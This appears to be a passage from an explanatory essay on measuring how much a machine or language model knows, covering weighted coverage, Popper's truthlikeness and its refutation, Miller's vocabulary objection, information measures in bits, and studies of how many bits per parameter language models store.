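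This account has trouble with mathematics. Necessary truths hold in every possible world, so a mathematician who proves a new theorem rules out no worlds and, by this measure, learns nothing. Similarly, someone who knows a fact gains nothing by discovering what follows from it. If the microphysical facts settle all the others, a being who knew every microphysical fact could learn nothing more by studying chemistry or biology. The measure also considers only the most remote world, so learning a truth that already holds there adds nothing. Philosophers usually explain the distance between worlds as a lack of similarity, but nobody has a clear account of that distance.

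Treanor therefore prefers to use similarity directly, so that how much someone knows depends on how closely the picture their knowledge provides resembles the world. An incomplete picture can still be a good likeness, as a painting of Genghis Khan can resemble him more or less closely without settling what year he was born or whether he ever tasted spearmint. Since the picture doesn't have to include everything that follows from its contents, a new theorem or a newly noticed consequence can improve it. Philosophers of science use a related idea to say how close a false theory comes to the truth.

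Treanor imagines two AI devices that each try to copy an apple. One makes a near-perfect replica, while the other makes something pebbly on the outside and as light as foam inside. The first device gets more right, but we can't explain its copy's greater similarity to the apple by counting shared properties. The philosopher Nelson Goodman observed that any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two, if we count every property we could describe.

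A proof by David Vander Laan, which Treanor quotes, shows why counting fails for whole worlds too. Suppose P is true in one world and false in another. For every truth Q that the worlds share, "if Q, then P" is true in the first world and false in the second. The worlds therefore differ on at least as many propositions as they share truths. Given infinitely many propositions, any two different worlds differ on the same number of them, however alike they are.

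Treanor admits that similarity is poorly understood and describes the proposal as "as much a retreat as an advance". Its advantage is that philosophers need an account of similarity anyway. Goodman considered counting only important properties, but complained that importance changes with context and interest. Treanor hopes that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of what anyone cares about. Electrons are alike in being negatively charged, for example, whereas things smaller than the moon have little in common. Truths would then have a size that doesn't depend on us, but Treanor only sketches the idea, and an examiner couldn't use it to calculate a score from a machine's answers.

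### Weighting facts by importance

In practice, an examiner can keep the list and give each fact a weight. Let wᵢ be the weight of fact i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the machine knows it and 0 if it doesn't. Then

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Weighted coverage is the same as ordinary coverage if all the weights are equal. On a finite list of independent facts, it also ranks machines in the same order as a simple version of the distance account. Suppose the distance between two worlds is the total weight of the facts on which they differ. The most remote world compatible with a machine's knowledge differs from ours on every fact the machine doesn't know, so its distance from ours is the total weight of those facts. This world is therefore nearer for a machine with higher weighted coverage. The weights take the place of similarity between worlds, but the examiner has to supply them.

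Consider two machines and five facts about aspirin. Machine X knows the two medical facts and machine Y knows the three historical ones, so machine Y leads by 60% to 40% on an unweighted count. A pharmacist might choose these weights:

| Fact | Weight | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum safe dose | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Whether it is safe with warfarin | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Year it went on sale | 1 | 0 | 1 |
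| Chemist who first made it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Company that first sold it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 3 |

A historian of medicine might choose these:

| Fact | Weight | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum safe dose | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether it is safe with warfarin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Year it went on sale | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Chemist who first made it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Company that first sold it | 2 | 0 | 2 |
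| Total | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Machine X scores 70% to machine Y's 30% with the pharmacist's weights, but 20% to Y's 80% with the historian's, although neither machine's answers have changed. Which machine comes first depends only on whether the facts that X alone knows weigh more than the facts that Y alone knows, because facts that both or neither know don't affect the difference between their scores. If one machine knows everything the other knows and more, it comes first under any positive weights. In every other case where the two know different facts, either machine can come first, depending on the weights.

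Fixed weights don't fully deal with Jones either. If each tape-measure reading counts for a thousandth of an encyclopaedia fact, Jones draws level with Smith after learning a thousand readings for every fact Smith knows, but Treanor holds that no number of readings would be enough. The examiner could give the readings no weight at all, or make each new one worth half as much as the last, so that their total never reaches twice the value of the first. In the second case, the value of a fact depends on what else the machine knows, so the examiner can no longer give each fact its own weight in advance.

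Some philosophers would weight truths in a similar way. According to Hu, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Stephen Grimm hold that a true belief is more valuable the more we want an answer to the question it settles. Hu objects that truth then can't be the only basic value, because two beliefs can be equally true and still differ in worth. *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* reports a similar objection from critics, who say that veritists give up their own view if they rank significant truths far above insignificant ones. This isn't a problem for an examiner, since a test can reward importance as well as truth. But the score then measures how much a machine knows that matters to someone, and publishing it without the weights would be misleading.

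An unweighted test still depends on a choice of weights. It gives every question a weight of one and every fact it leaves out a weight of zero, and a fact that comes up in three questions counts three times. When Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates from SimpleQA and balanced its topics, they in effect changed the weights. If an examiner publishes the result for each question, a pharmacist and a historian can each calculate a score using their own weights.

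## How false beliefs affect the measure

False beliefs don't lower |B ∩ T|, so machines B and C tied in the 100-fact example despite machine B's 30 extra errors. The count also doesn't reflect how wrong a false belief is. The solar system has eight planets, so a machine that believes there are nine is much closer to the truth than one that believes there are nine billion, but neither belief is in T. Philosophers call this closeness to the truth truthlikeness or verisimilitude. The first serious attempt to define it closely resembled the overlap measure.

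### Popper's definition

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that scientific theories are usually false and that science makes progress anyway. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains, both can be right only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. Popper published a definition of this closeness in 1963. It treats a theory as a set of sentences with closure, so the theory contains everything that follows logically from it. T is the set of all true sentences in some language, and F is the set of all false ones. Each theory A then has two parts:

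- its truth content, A ∩ T, which is the set of true sentences in A;
- its falsity content, A ∩ F, which is the set of false sentences in A.

Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if

A ∩ T ⊇ B ∩ T and A ∩ F ⊆ B ∩ F

and the two theories differ in at least one of these parts. (B here is a rival theory, not a machine's belief set.) In words, A must have all of B's truths and no falsehoods that B lacks, and it must also have an extra truth or be free of one of B's falsehoods.

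If a machine draws every consequence of what it believes, its belief set is a theory in this sense, and its truth content is the overlap between its beliefs and the facts. But Popper's rule compares theories by whether one set contains another, without counting members, so it avoids Treanor's objections to counting. However, it leaves many pairs of theories unranked.

The rule counts both truths and falsehoods because neither the amount of information in a theory nor its accuracy is enough alone. Cevolani (2011) makes this point in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information* with examples like these. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. "It is hot" and "it is dry" contain the same amount of information, but only the first is true. "It is hot" and "it is hot and rainy" are equally accurate, but the second contains more information.

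### Why the definition fails

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under Popper's rule, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other theory. If the other theory is true, this follows because a false theory has at least one falsehood and a true one has none. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give a short two-step proof for two false theories, A and B, in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*.

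1. Suppose A contains a truth t that B lacks. Take any falsehood f in A. The sentence "f and t" follows from A, and it is false because f is false. B can't contain it, since B would then contain t as well. So A also has a falsehood that B lacks.
2. Suppose B contains a falsehood f that A lacks. Take any falsehood g in A. The sentence "if g, then f" is true, because standard logic counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false. It follows from f, so B contains it. A can't contain it, since A contains g and would then contain f as well. So B also has a truth that A lacks.

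A is closer to the truth only if it has an extra truth or one fewer falsehood. Adding a truth always adds a falsehood, and removing a falsehood always removes a truth, so A can never meet both of Popper's conditions.

Suppose it is rainy and not cold. One machine believes that it is cold, rainy and windy, and a second believes that it is cold, dry and windy. The first machine ought to be closer to the truth, because it is right about the rain. But it also believes "it is cold and rainy", which is false and which the second machine doesn't believe. The second machine also believes "if it is cold, it is dry", which is true because it isn't cold, and which the first machine has to reject.

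According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper responded that a precise definition was unnecessary. Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper’s Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, later defends the rule as a reasonable Pareto criterion, which ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. That suggests keeping the rule and changing which truths and falsehoods it compares.

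The proof depends on closure. If each machine holds only the three beliefs just listed and draws no conclusions from them, Popper's rule ranks the machines correctly. One machine has the truths "rainy" and "windy" and the falsehood "cold", while the other has the truth "windy" and the falsehoods "cold" and "dry", so the rule puts the first machine ahead. No real machine draws every consequence, so the theorem is mainly a warning about giving machines credit for what follows from their beliefs.

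### Counting every consequence

In the weather example, three yes-or-no facts give eight possible kinds of weather. If we count logically equivalent sentences as one proposition, each proposition corresponds to the set of kinds of weather it allows, so there are 2⁸, or 256, propositions. Half of them, 128, allow the actual weather and are therefore true.

A proposition entails every proposition that allows all the possibilities it does. If it allows k of the eight, it has 2⁸⁻ᵏ consequences, including itself. "It is cold, dry and still" allows one possibility, so it has 128 consequences. "It is hot" allows four and has 16. The table shows the results for machines that draw every consequence of what they believe.

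| The machine believes it is | Beliefs | True beliefs (overlap) | Coverage | Belief accuracy | Jaccard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy | 128 | 128 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| hot and rainy | 64 | 64 | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| hot | 16 | 16 | 12.5% | 100% | 0.13 |
| cold, rainy and windy | 128 | 64 | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| cold, dry and still | 128 | 64 | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| cold | 16 | 8 | 6.3% | 50% | 0.06 |

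The machine that is wrong on every point has four times the overlap of the machine whose only belief, that it is hot, is true. The Jaccard ratio ranks them in the same order, even though it takes false beliefs into account. Both measures give the same score to the machine with three mistakes and the machine with one.

If there are finitely many basic facts and a machine draws every consequence of its beliefs, any mistake makes its belief accuracy exactly 50%. A false belief rules out the actual weather. Adding the actual weather to the possibilities that a false consequence allows turns it into a true consequence, and removing the actual weather from a true consequence reverses the change. The true and false consequences therefore pair off exactly. A machine that was right about a million basic facts and wrong about one would still have a belief accuracy of 50%. Subtracting the number of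 false beliefs from the number of true ones doesn't help, because every machine with a mistake would then score zero.

### Truth content alone

One way around the theorem is to ignore falsehoods and compare only truth content, as Popper was tempted to do. This is the overlap measure without the counting. It can rank some false theories, but it ranks them badly, because a false theory gains truth content whenever it becomes logically stronger, whatever is added. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the belief that there are nine planets, all made of green cheese, comes out closer to the truth than the belief that there are nine planets. Philosophers call this the child's play objection, because anyone can raise a false theory's ranking by adding nonsense to it.

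In the weather example, a machine that believes it is cold has eight true beliefs. If it also believes it is dry, it has 32, and if it then believes there is no wind, it has 64. The additional true beliefs are claims such as "it is dry or windy", which follows from the mistaken belief that it is dry but is true only because it is windy.

A factual test can reward mistakes in the same way. Suppose a machine believes Sydney is the capital of Australia. It can use that belief to answer correctly when asked whether the capital is in the southern hemisphere, whether it is on the mainland, and whether it has more than 100,000 people. A machine that has no idea what the capital is and doesn't answer scores nothing. The first machine probably knows more about Australia, but an examiner could raise its score as much as they liked by adding similar questions.

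### Relevant consequences

Much of the trouble comes from counting the same belief again through its consequences. If a machine mistakenly believes "it is dry", it seems pointless to penalise it again for "if it is hot, it is dry" or reward it for "if it is cold, it is dry". Several philosophers have therefore applied Popper's rule only to a selection of relevant consequences. Together, these must be equivalent to the original theory, so that none of its content is lost.

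The simplest selection contains only basic facts, which here are whether it is hot, rainy and windy. Cevolani and Festa (2020), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, describe a score that they had earlier developed with Vincenzo Crupi:

score = (true basic beliefs − false basic beliefs) / number of basic facts

"Cold, dry and still" scores −1, "cold, dry and windy" −1/3, and "cold, rainy and windy" 1/3. "Hot" also scores 1/3, since it contains one truth and no mistakes. If each question is a basic fact, this formula is the same as AA-Omniscience's, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

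But this selection leaves out part of the content of some theories. "It is hot or rainy" doesn't settle either basic fact, so it scores zero, as if the machine had no opinion. "It is cold or dry" also scores zero, although it is false.

Schurz and Weingartner (2010), in *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem*, use a wider selection that includes "or" statements built from basic facts and their opposites. It gives sensible rankings, such as "hot and dry" above "dry" and "dry" above "cold and dry". They also offer a numerical version, which agrees with the ranking wherever the ranking applies. An "or" statement with k parts, of which v are true and at least one is false, scores

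(v / k) × (n − k + 1)! / n!

where n is the number of basic facts and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. "Hot or dry" therefore scores 1/2 × 2/6, which is 1/6. "Hot, dry or windy" scores 2/3 × 1/6, which is 1/9. Both statements are true, and the more informative one scores higher, as Popper thought it should.

The ranking without numbers never puts a false theory above a true one, however empty the true one is. Newton's mechanics, which is strictly false, could never rank above "either it is raining or it isn't". Using numbers fixes this, but only if each theory has finitely many relevant consequences. The approach is also hard to extend from simple examples to the richer languages that real theories need.

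### Likeness between possible worlds

Tichý instead measured how much the possibilities a belief allows resemble the actual world, which is similar to the account of knowledge that Treanor prefers. In the weather example, the distance between two kinds of weather is the number of basic facts on which they differ. "Cold, rainy and windy" is at distance 1 from the actual weather, and "cold, dry and still" is at distance 3. A belief that allows several possibilities gets their average distance. "Hot" allows four, at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2, so its average is 1.0.

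| Belief about the weather | Overlap if the machine draws every consequence | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy | 128 | 0 |
| hot and rainy | 64 | 0.5 |
| hot | 16 | 1.0 |
| cold, rainy and windy | 64 | 1.0 |
| no opinion | 1 | 1.5 |
| hot and dry | 32 | 1.5 |
| cold | 8 | 2.0 |
| cold, dry and windy | 64 | 2.0 |
| cold and dry | 32 | 2.5 |
| cold, dry and still | 64 | 3.0 |

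(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but its own distances average 1.0 and 2.0.)

The machine that is wrong on every point now ranks last, and each mistake counts against a belief. A false belief can also rank above a true one. "Cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than having no opinion, which seems reasonable because the false belief gets two of the three facts right.

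When a machine gives separate answers to yes-or-no questions, the average distance is the number of wrong answers plus half the number of unanswered questions. An unanswered question counts as half a mistake because it leaves open one right answer and one wrong one. If the 100 facts in the earlier example were answers to yes-or-no questions, the average distance would be 30 for machine A, 40 for machine B and 25 for machine C. Ranking the machines by right answers minus wrong answers gives the same order (C, A, B).

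Cevolani and Festa prove a more general version of this result. They say a belief partially entails a basic fact if the fact holds in more than half of the possibilities the belief allows. "Hot or rainy" allows six possibilities, and it is hot in four of them, so the belief gives some information about the heat. They measure this information as 2 × (4/6 − 1/2), or 1/3. The belief gives the same amount about the rain and none about the wind, so its score is 2/3 divided by the three basic facts, or about 0.22. Information about falsehoods counts against a belief in the same way. They expected this measure to refine Popper's idea, but it turned out to rank every pair of beliefs exactly as the average distance does. Counting can therefore reproduce the likeness approach if it includes partial information.

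Oddly, under averaging, a machine can move further from the truth by learning something true. Suppose a machine has narrowed the number of planets down to 8, 9 or 20, and then correctly rules out 9. Its average distance from the right answer, 8, rises from 4.3 to 6, because it has eliminated an answer that was nearly right and kept one that is far off. Popper would have said that this machine has made progress, which seems right.

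The encyclopedia defends this drawback with a longer series of beliefs. The false belief that there are between 10 and 20 planets gets worse as a machine narrows it towards exactly 20. It would then be strange if the true belief "8, or between 10 and 20" got better as the machine narrowed it in the same way towards "8 or 20". Averaging only partly fits this argument, because the true belief's average distance from the actual number rises from 6.4 to 8.4 but then falls to 6.0 by the last step.

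Other formulas also have faults. Cevolani describes one that combines only the nearest and farthest possibilities. A machine never scores worse under it for making a true belief more specific, but the formula leaves out all the possibilities in between. Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed combining the distance of the nearest possibility with the sum of all the distances. If we average the two, "cold" is 4.5 from the truth, "cold and dry" is 3.5 and "cold, dry and still" is 3, so the machine again gets closer to the truth by adding mistakes. Schurz and Weingartner complain that there is no objective way to choose between such formulas. This is a fair objection to using the distances as exact amounts, but it matters less for complete descriptions of the weather, where each belief allows only one possibility.

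### Miller's objection

In 1974, Miller pointed out a deeper problem with the likeness approach. The distance between two kinds of weather depends on which facts we treat as basic. Miller called weather "Minnesotan" if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is either both hot and windy or neither. Someone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is hot, rainy and windy, and vice versa. The two vocabularies can therefore describe the same kinds of weather.

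The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The number of mistakes in three false beliefs then changes as follows.

| Belief | Mistakes | The same belief in Miller's terms | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

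The ranking reverses, although neither the weather nor the beliefs have changed. Methods based on relevant consequences have the same problem, because they also need a list of basic facts. The raw count of true consequences avoids this problem by treating all propositions alike, but as a result it gives each of the three beliefs 64 truths in either vocabulary and can't distinguish them.

Logic gives no reason to call "Minnesotan" an artificial combination of two simpler terms, because a speaker of Miller's language could define "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or neither". Any reason to prefer "rainy" has to come from outside logic.

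One possible source is the world itself, if some properties are more natural than others, as Treanor hopes. David Armstrong thought we would learn which ones from developed science. This would give a single correct ranking, but we could use it only if we knew the right properties. Someone who has learned only that it is rainy can't say whether "cold, rainy, windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", because in Miller's terms the second may be closer. We might find evidence about which properties are natural, for instance by seeing which ones have effects, and then weight the possible rankings by their probability.

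Tichý denied that the two languages describe the same possibilities. In ordinary terms, "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" differ on one fact, but their supposed translations differ on three. If a possibility's distance from others is part of its identity, at least one of the translations must be wrong. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback. Two groups of forecasters could face the same weather with the same evidence, and one would end up close to the truth and the other far from it, with no common scale for comparing them.

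Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, accepts that closeness depends on a chosen set of basic attributes but argues that this is harmless, just as it is harmless that a length is a different number in metres and in yards. The comparison helps little, because changing from metres to yards never makes the shorter of two planks the longer one, whereas Miller's change of terms reverses the order. Miller replied in *Not Much Has Changed. A Rejoinder to Raclavský* that the paper did not significantly advance the discussion.

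Eric Barnes argued in 1991 that a change of language can alter how many basic sentences a theory gets right but not, under certain assumptions, how many of them someone knows. If so, the reversal is a problem for counting true beliefs more than for measuring knowledge. Britton, in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, replies that looking at what people know can't avoid the question of when two properties are the same.

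Eyre (2024) offers a more recent reply in *Corroboration and uncertainty*. Every scientific measurement and prediction has a margin of error, and Eyre argues that once these margins are included, a change of description preserves the ranking of predictions, at least in some important cases. This may explain why working scientists rarely run into Miller's problem. The reply is most convincing for measured quantities such as temperature, and it doesn't help an examiner decide which yes-or-no questions to ask.

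### Choosing the questions

A test made of separate questions avoids the Tichý–Miller theorem because it scores the machine's answers and gives no credit for what follows from them. It also avoids the child's play objection, since another wrong answer never raises the score. But it does this by treating the questions as the basic facts, so Miller's objection applies to the examiner's choice of questions.

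The effect can occur with ordinary words. Suppose a chemist was born in 1840 and died in 1910, aged 70, taking age at death to be the difference between the two years. One examiner asks for the years of birth and death. Another asks for the year of birth and the age at death. Both tests cover the same information, because either pair of answers determines the other.

| | Born | Died | Age at death | Score on birth and death | Score on birth and age |
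|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1840 | 1910 | 70 | – | – |
| Machine P | 1850 | 1920 | 70 | 0 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |
| Machine Q | 1850 | 1910 | 60 | 1 out of 2 | 0 out of 2 |

Machine Q wins the first test and machine P wins the second. If the examiner asks for all three numbers, the machines tie, but that choice is no more neutral than the other two. A machine that knew both dates would get full marks on every version, so the choice matters only for machines that have some facts wrong or missing.

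The examiner usually has good practical reasons for choosing one set of questions. People want to know whether it will rain, and hardly anyone wants to know whether the heat and the rain will coincide. A historian dating a letter needs the year the chemist died, while an actuary studying lifespans needs the age. If the purpose doesn't determine which questions to use, the examiner can score the same beliefs under several reasonable sets and see whether the ranking changes.

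## Measuring knowledge in bits

A bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. Measuring beliefs in bits avoids the problem of deciding how many separate beliefs a machine has, because the score depends only on how many possibilities the beliefs rule out. In 2020 Straccia, in *How Much Knowledge Is in a Knowledge Base?*, proposed such a measure for propositional logic, in which every statement consists of basic yes-or-no propositions joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". Straccia sets four axioms:

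- A statement that is true whatever happens carries no knowledge, and a contradiction carries an infinite amount.
- A statement that entails another carries at least as much knowledge, and more if the entailment doesn't also run the other way. All basic propositions count equally, so "it is hot" carries as much as "it is windy".
- Only the basic propositions that appear in a statement affect its score.
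- A consistent statement carries at most one unit for each basic proposition in it, and reaches this maximum if it leaves exactly one possibility open.

The following formula satisfies all four:

knowledge = n − log₂ m

where n is the number of basic propositions and m is the number of possibilities the statement leaves open. In the weather example there are three basic propositions and eight kinds of weather. "Hot" leaves four open, so it carries 3 − log₂ 4, or 1 bit. Counting only the proposition in the statement gives 1 − log₂ 1, which is also 1. The two always agree, because each extra proposition adds one to n and doubles m.

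This measure avoids several problems with counting. A machine can't raise its score by listing a consequence of what it already believes. Miller's change of vocabulary makes no difference either, since "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" describe the same eight kinds of weather. But Straccia assumes, without checking, that the actual world is among the possibilities left open. On a hot, rainy and windy day, a machine that believes it is cold, dry and still scores 3 bits, the same as a machine that is right about everything. It also gets the maximum score on Straccia's "accuracy" index, which is only the number of bits divided by the number of basic propositions. A single unnoticed contradiction would make a knowledge base's score infinite.

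### Adding a truth set

A measure can take truth into account by scoring only the true consequences of a belief. If the belief is false, its true consequences are together equivalent to the claim that the weather is either as the machine believes or as it actually is. This claim leaves open every possibility the belief did, plus the actual weather.

| Belief | Possibilities left open | Straccia's measure | Bits in the true consequences |
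|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| hot and rainy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| hot, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| cold | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| cold, dry and still | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| hot and not hot | 0 | infinite | 3 |

This removes the infinite score, but the contradiction still gets the maximum score, and the child's play objection applies here as it did to truth content.

A better method is to fix the questions in advance and give each right answer log₂ of the number of possible answers. This is weighted coverage with bits as the weights. A yes-or-no question is worth 1 bit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts an institution's founding year at about 9 bits, since it could be any of roughly 500 years. Bits make the weights less arbitrary, but they don't measure importance. In the aspirin example, the year the drug went on sale would count several times as much as whether it is safe with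 warfarin.

Some possible answers are also more likely than others. In *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures*, Straccia and Giovanni Casini account for this by assigning a belief −log₂ P bits, where P is the total probability of the possibilities it leaves open. If it rains one day in eight, "rainy" has 3 bits and "dry" has about 0.19. If all possibilities are equally likely, the formula gives the same result as Straccia's original one.

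They use the new measure to decide what else a machine should give up when it has to drop a belief. The machine adds back the most likely possibility in which that belief is false, or all of them if several tie. Suppose a machine believes that it is hot and rainy, which has a probability of 20%, then discovers that its rain gauge is broken and has to drop its belief that it is rainy. If the most likely dry weather is hot and still, with a probability of 30%, the machine's new belief has a probability of 50%. It still believes that it is hot, and its knowledge falls from 2.32 bits to 1 bit. The machine would lose the same 1.32 bits if the day had been dry all along, so under this measure it loses knowledge even when it corrects a mistake.

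### Bits per parameter

The probabilities a language model gives to answers can stand in for a list of the possibilities its beliefs leave open, which nobody can write out. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Because the researchers had made up every fact, they knew the whole truth set and how much information it contained.

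| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.6 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.6 |
| Gender | 2 | 1.0 |

The total is 47.6 bits per person before rounding. The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines the city. The model has to learn which names are in use as well. There are 160 million possible names, so if 10 million are in use, this adds another 4 bits per person.

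If an attribute has D possible values and the model gives the right one a probability of p, then

bits learned = log₂ D + log₂ p

A model that is certain of the right university scores the full 8.2 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 50% scores 7.2. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 300 universities scores 0. If it gives the right one a probability of only 1 in 1,200, it scores −2 bits, so confident mistakes lower the total. Allen-Zhu and Li ignored how well the model predicted the filler between the facts, such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members". They then divided the total by the number of parameters (the network's weights).

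When the models had seen each fact 1,000 times, the best stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the figure was about 1. The network's depth, width and design made little difference with enough training. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each barely changed how much the models stored, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

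At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Real training data also contains junk, which can reduce this capacity. When seven-eighths of the text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. When the useful text began with a special token, which marked it much as a web address might, they stored half as much.

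Later estimates vary with the task. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found about 1.6 bits per parameter for simple questions, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 for random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) showed very small models each fact in a random set up to 40,000 times and required them to get every fact right. On the larger sets, the smallest models that succeeded held 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

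Basareh and colleagues also report that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the network, but this result doesn't count the table in which the model keeps a row of numbers for each name. For the largest set, of 49,920 facts, the rest of the network had 4,617 parameters. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 for each of those parameters, and an ordinary parameter takes up at most 32 bits of memory. Most of the information must therefore be in the table, which grows with the number of names.

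A model can also lose bits without losing many true beliefs. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) repeated the biography test with models in which most weights could take only three values. At 50 million parameters, these stored only 6% as many bits as an ordinary model of the same size. They had learned much more earlier in training and then lost it. In the 25-million-parameter models the authors examined most closely, the loss came from the month of birth, which the models had never predicted better than chance. Their other predictions barely changed, so a count of right answers would presumably have changed little too. Under the formula, a model that gives the right month a probability of one in a billion loses about 26 bits, about as many as it gains by knowing three universities perfectly.

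### Stored data and true beliefs

A model may store a fact in a form that it can't use. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowing that Paris is the capital of France from remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". In their main experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li described each person in many wordings, and the models could later answer questions about them. Models that saw only one fixed biography per person stored almost as many bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that models trained this way could use almost none of what they had memorised to answer questions. An examiner who fills B by asking questions would find almost no beliefs in such a model, although its bit count would be close to the maximum.

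*FictionalQA* (2025) provides similar evidence. It uses realistic documents about invented events so that a model can't already know the answers. Training on plain lists of the invented facts improved a model's answers least, and training on more varied documents improved them more.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. A model gives a higher probability to a string it has stored, which lets software compress the string into fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised. As the researchers added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the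 average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

A random string is neither true nor false, so this figure estimates how much a model can store, which need not be knowledge. For real text, Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation, which is what the model has learned about the patterns behind the text. For example, a model that can do arithmetic can work out 2¹⁰⁰ without having memorised the answer. They count information about a passage as memorised only if a reference model, trained on much more text, doesn't supply it. Once there was more training text than the models could store, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. A model can therefore hold fewer memorised bits but more true beliefs.

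False sentences also add to a model's memorised bits. The documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false beliefs would do so just as accurate documents would. In the biography experiments, storing the training data accurately is the same as storing truths, because everything in the data is true by definition. This doesn't hold for ordinary web text, which includes false statements.

In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove that limited storage alone can produce false beliefs. They consider a long list of plausible claims, of which a small random selection are true. The model sees every true claim in training and then must decide which claims on the list to accept. If it retains b bits per true claim and accepts all the true ones, it must also accept at least a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the false ones.

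Suppose there are a million false claims for every true one. A model that accepts every true claim but retains only 10 bits per fact would also accept at least 977 falsehoods for each truth. Its coverage would be 100% and its belief accuracy about 0.1%. To avoid falsehoods altogether, it would need about 21 bits per fact, enough to specify which claims are true. The result applies to facts that follow no pattern, and a model can reduce its errors by accepting fewer claims, though this lowers its coverage. It may help explain why models make so many mistakes about obscure dates and names.

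If facts take up space, a model's coverage of obscure facts should also indicate its size. Li tested this on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters doubled, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li uses this relationship to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, but the estimates can be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. A model that refuses to answer will also look smaller than it is.

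### Machines that know infinitely many truths

Measuring knowledge in bits is no better than counting truths for telling apart machines that each know infinitely many independent truths. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander compares such machines using ordinals, which extend the whole numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω · 2, ω² and far larger ones.

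Alexander's machines spend eternity listing what they know. They know every logical truth, draw the conclusions that follow from what they know, and know nothing false. Their scores depend on the ordinals they can name, where a name is a computer program:

- A program that prints nothing is a name for 0.
- A program that prints only names of ordinals is itself a name, for the smallest ordinal greater than all of those.

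A program that prints only the name for 0 is a name for 1, and one that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever is a name for ω. A machine's score is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a name. If machine R knows names for all the whole numbers and no other ordinals, it scores ω. If machine S also knows that the program for ω is a name, but knows no names for larger ordinals, it scores ω + 1. Both machines know infinitely many truths, but the measure ranks S above R.

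Alexander also proves that one machine outranks another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is truthful. Suppose S knows a program that prints every name R knows, and knows that R makes no mistakes. S can conclude that this program names an ordinal larger than any R can name. No machine can outrank itself, so no machine can have this kind of knowledge about itself. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* proves the closely related result that a truthful machine that knows basic logic and arithmetic can know its own code or know that everything it knows is true, but not both.

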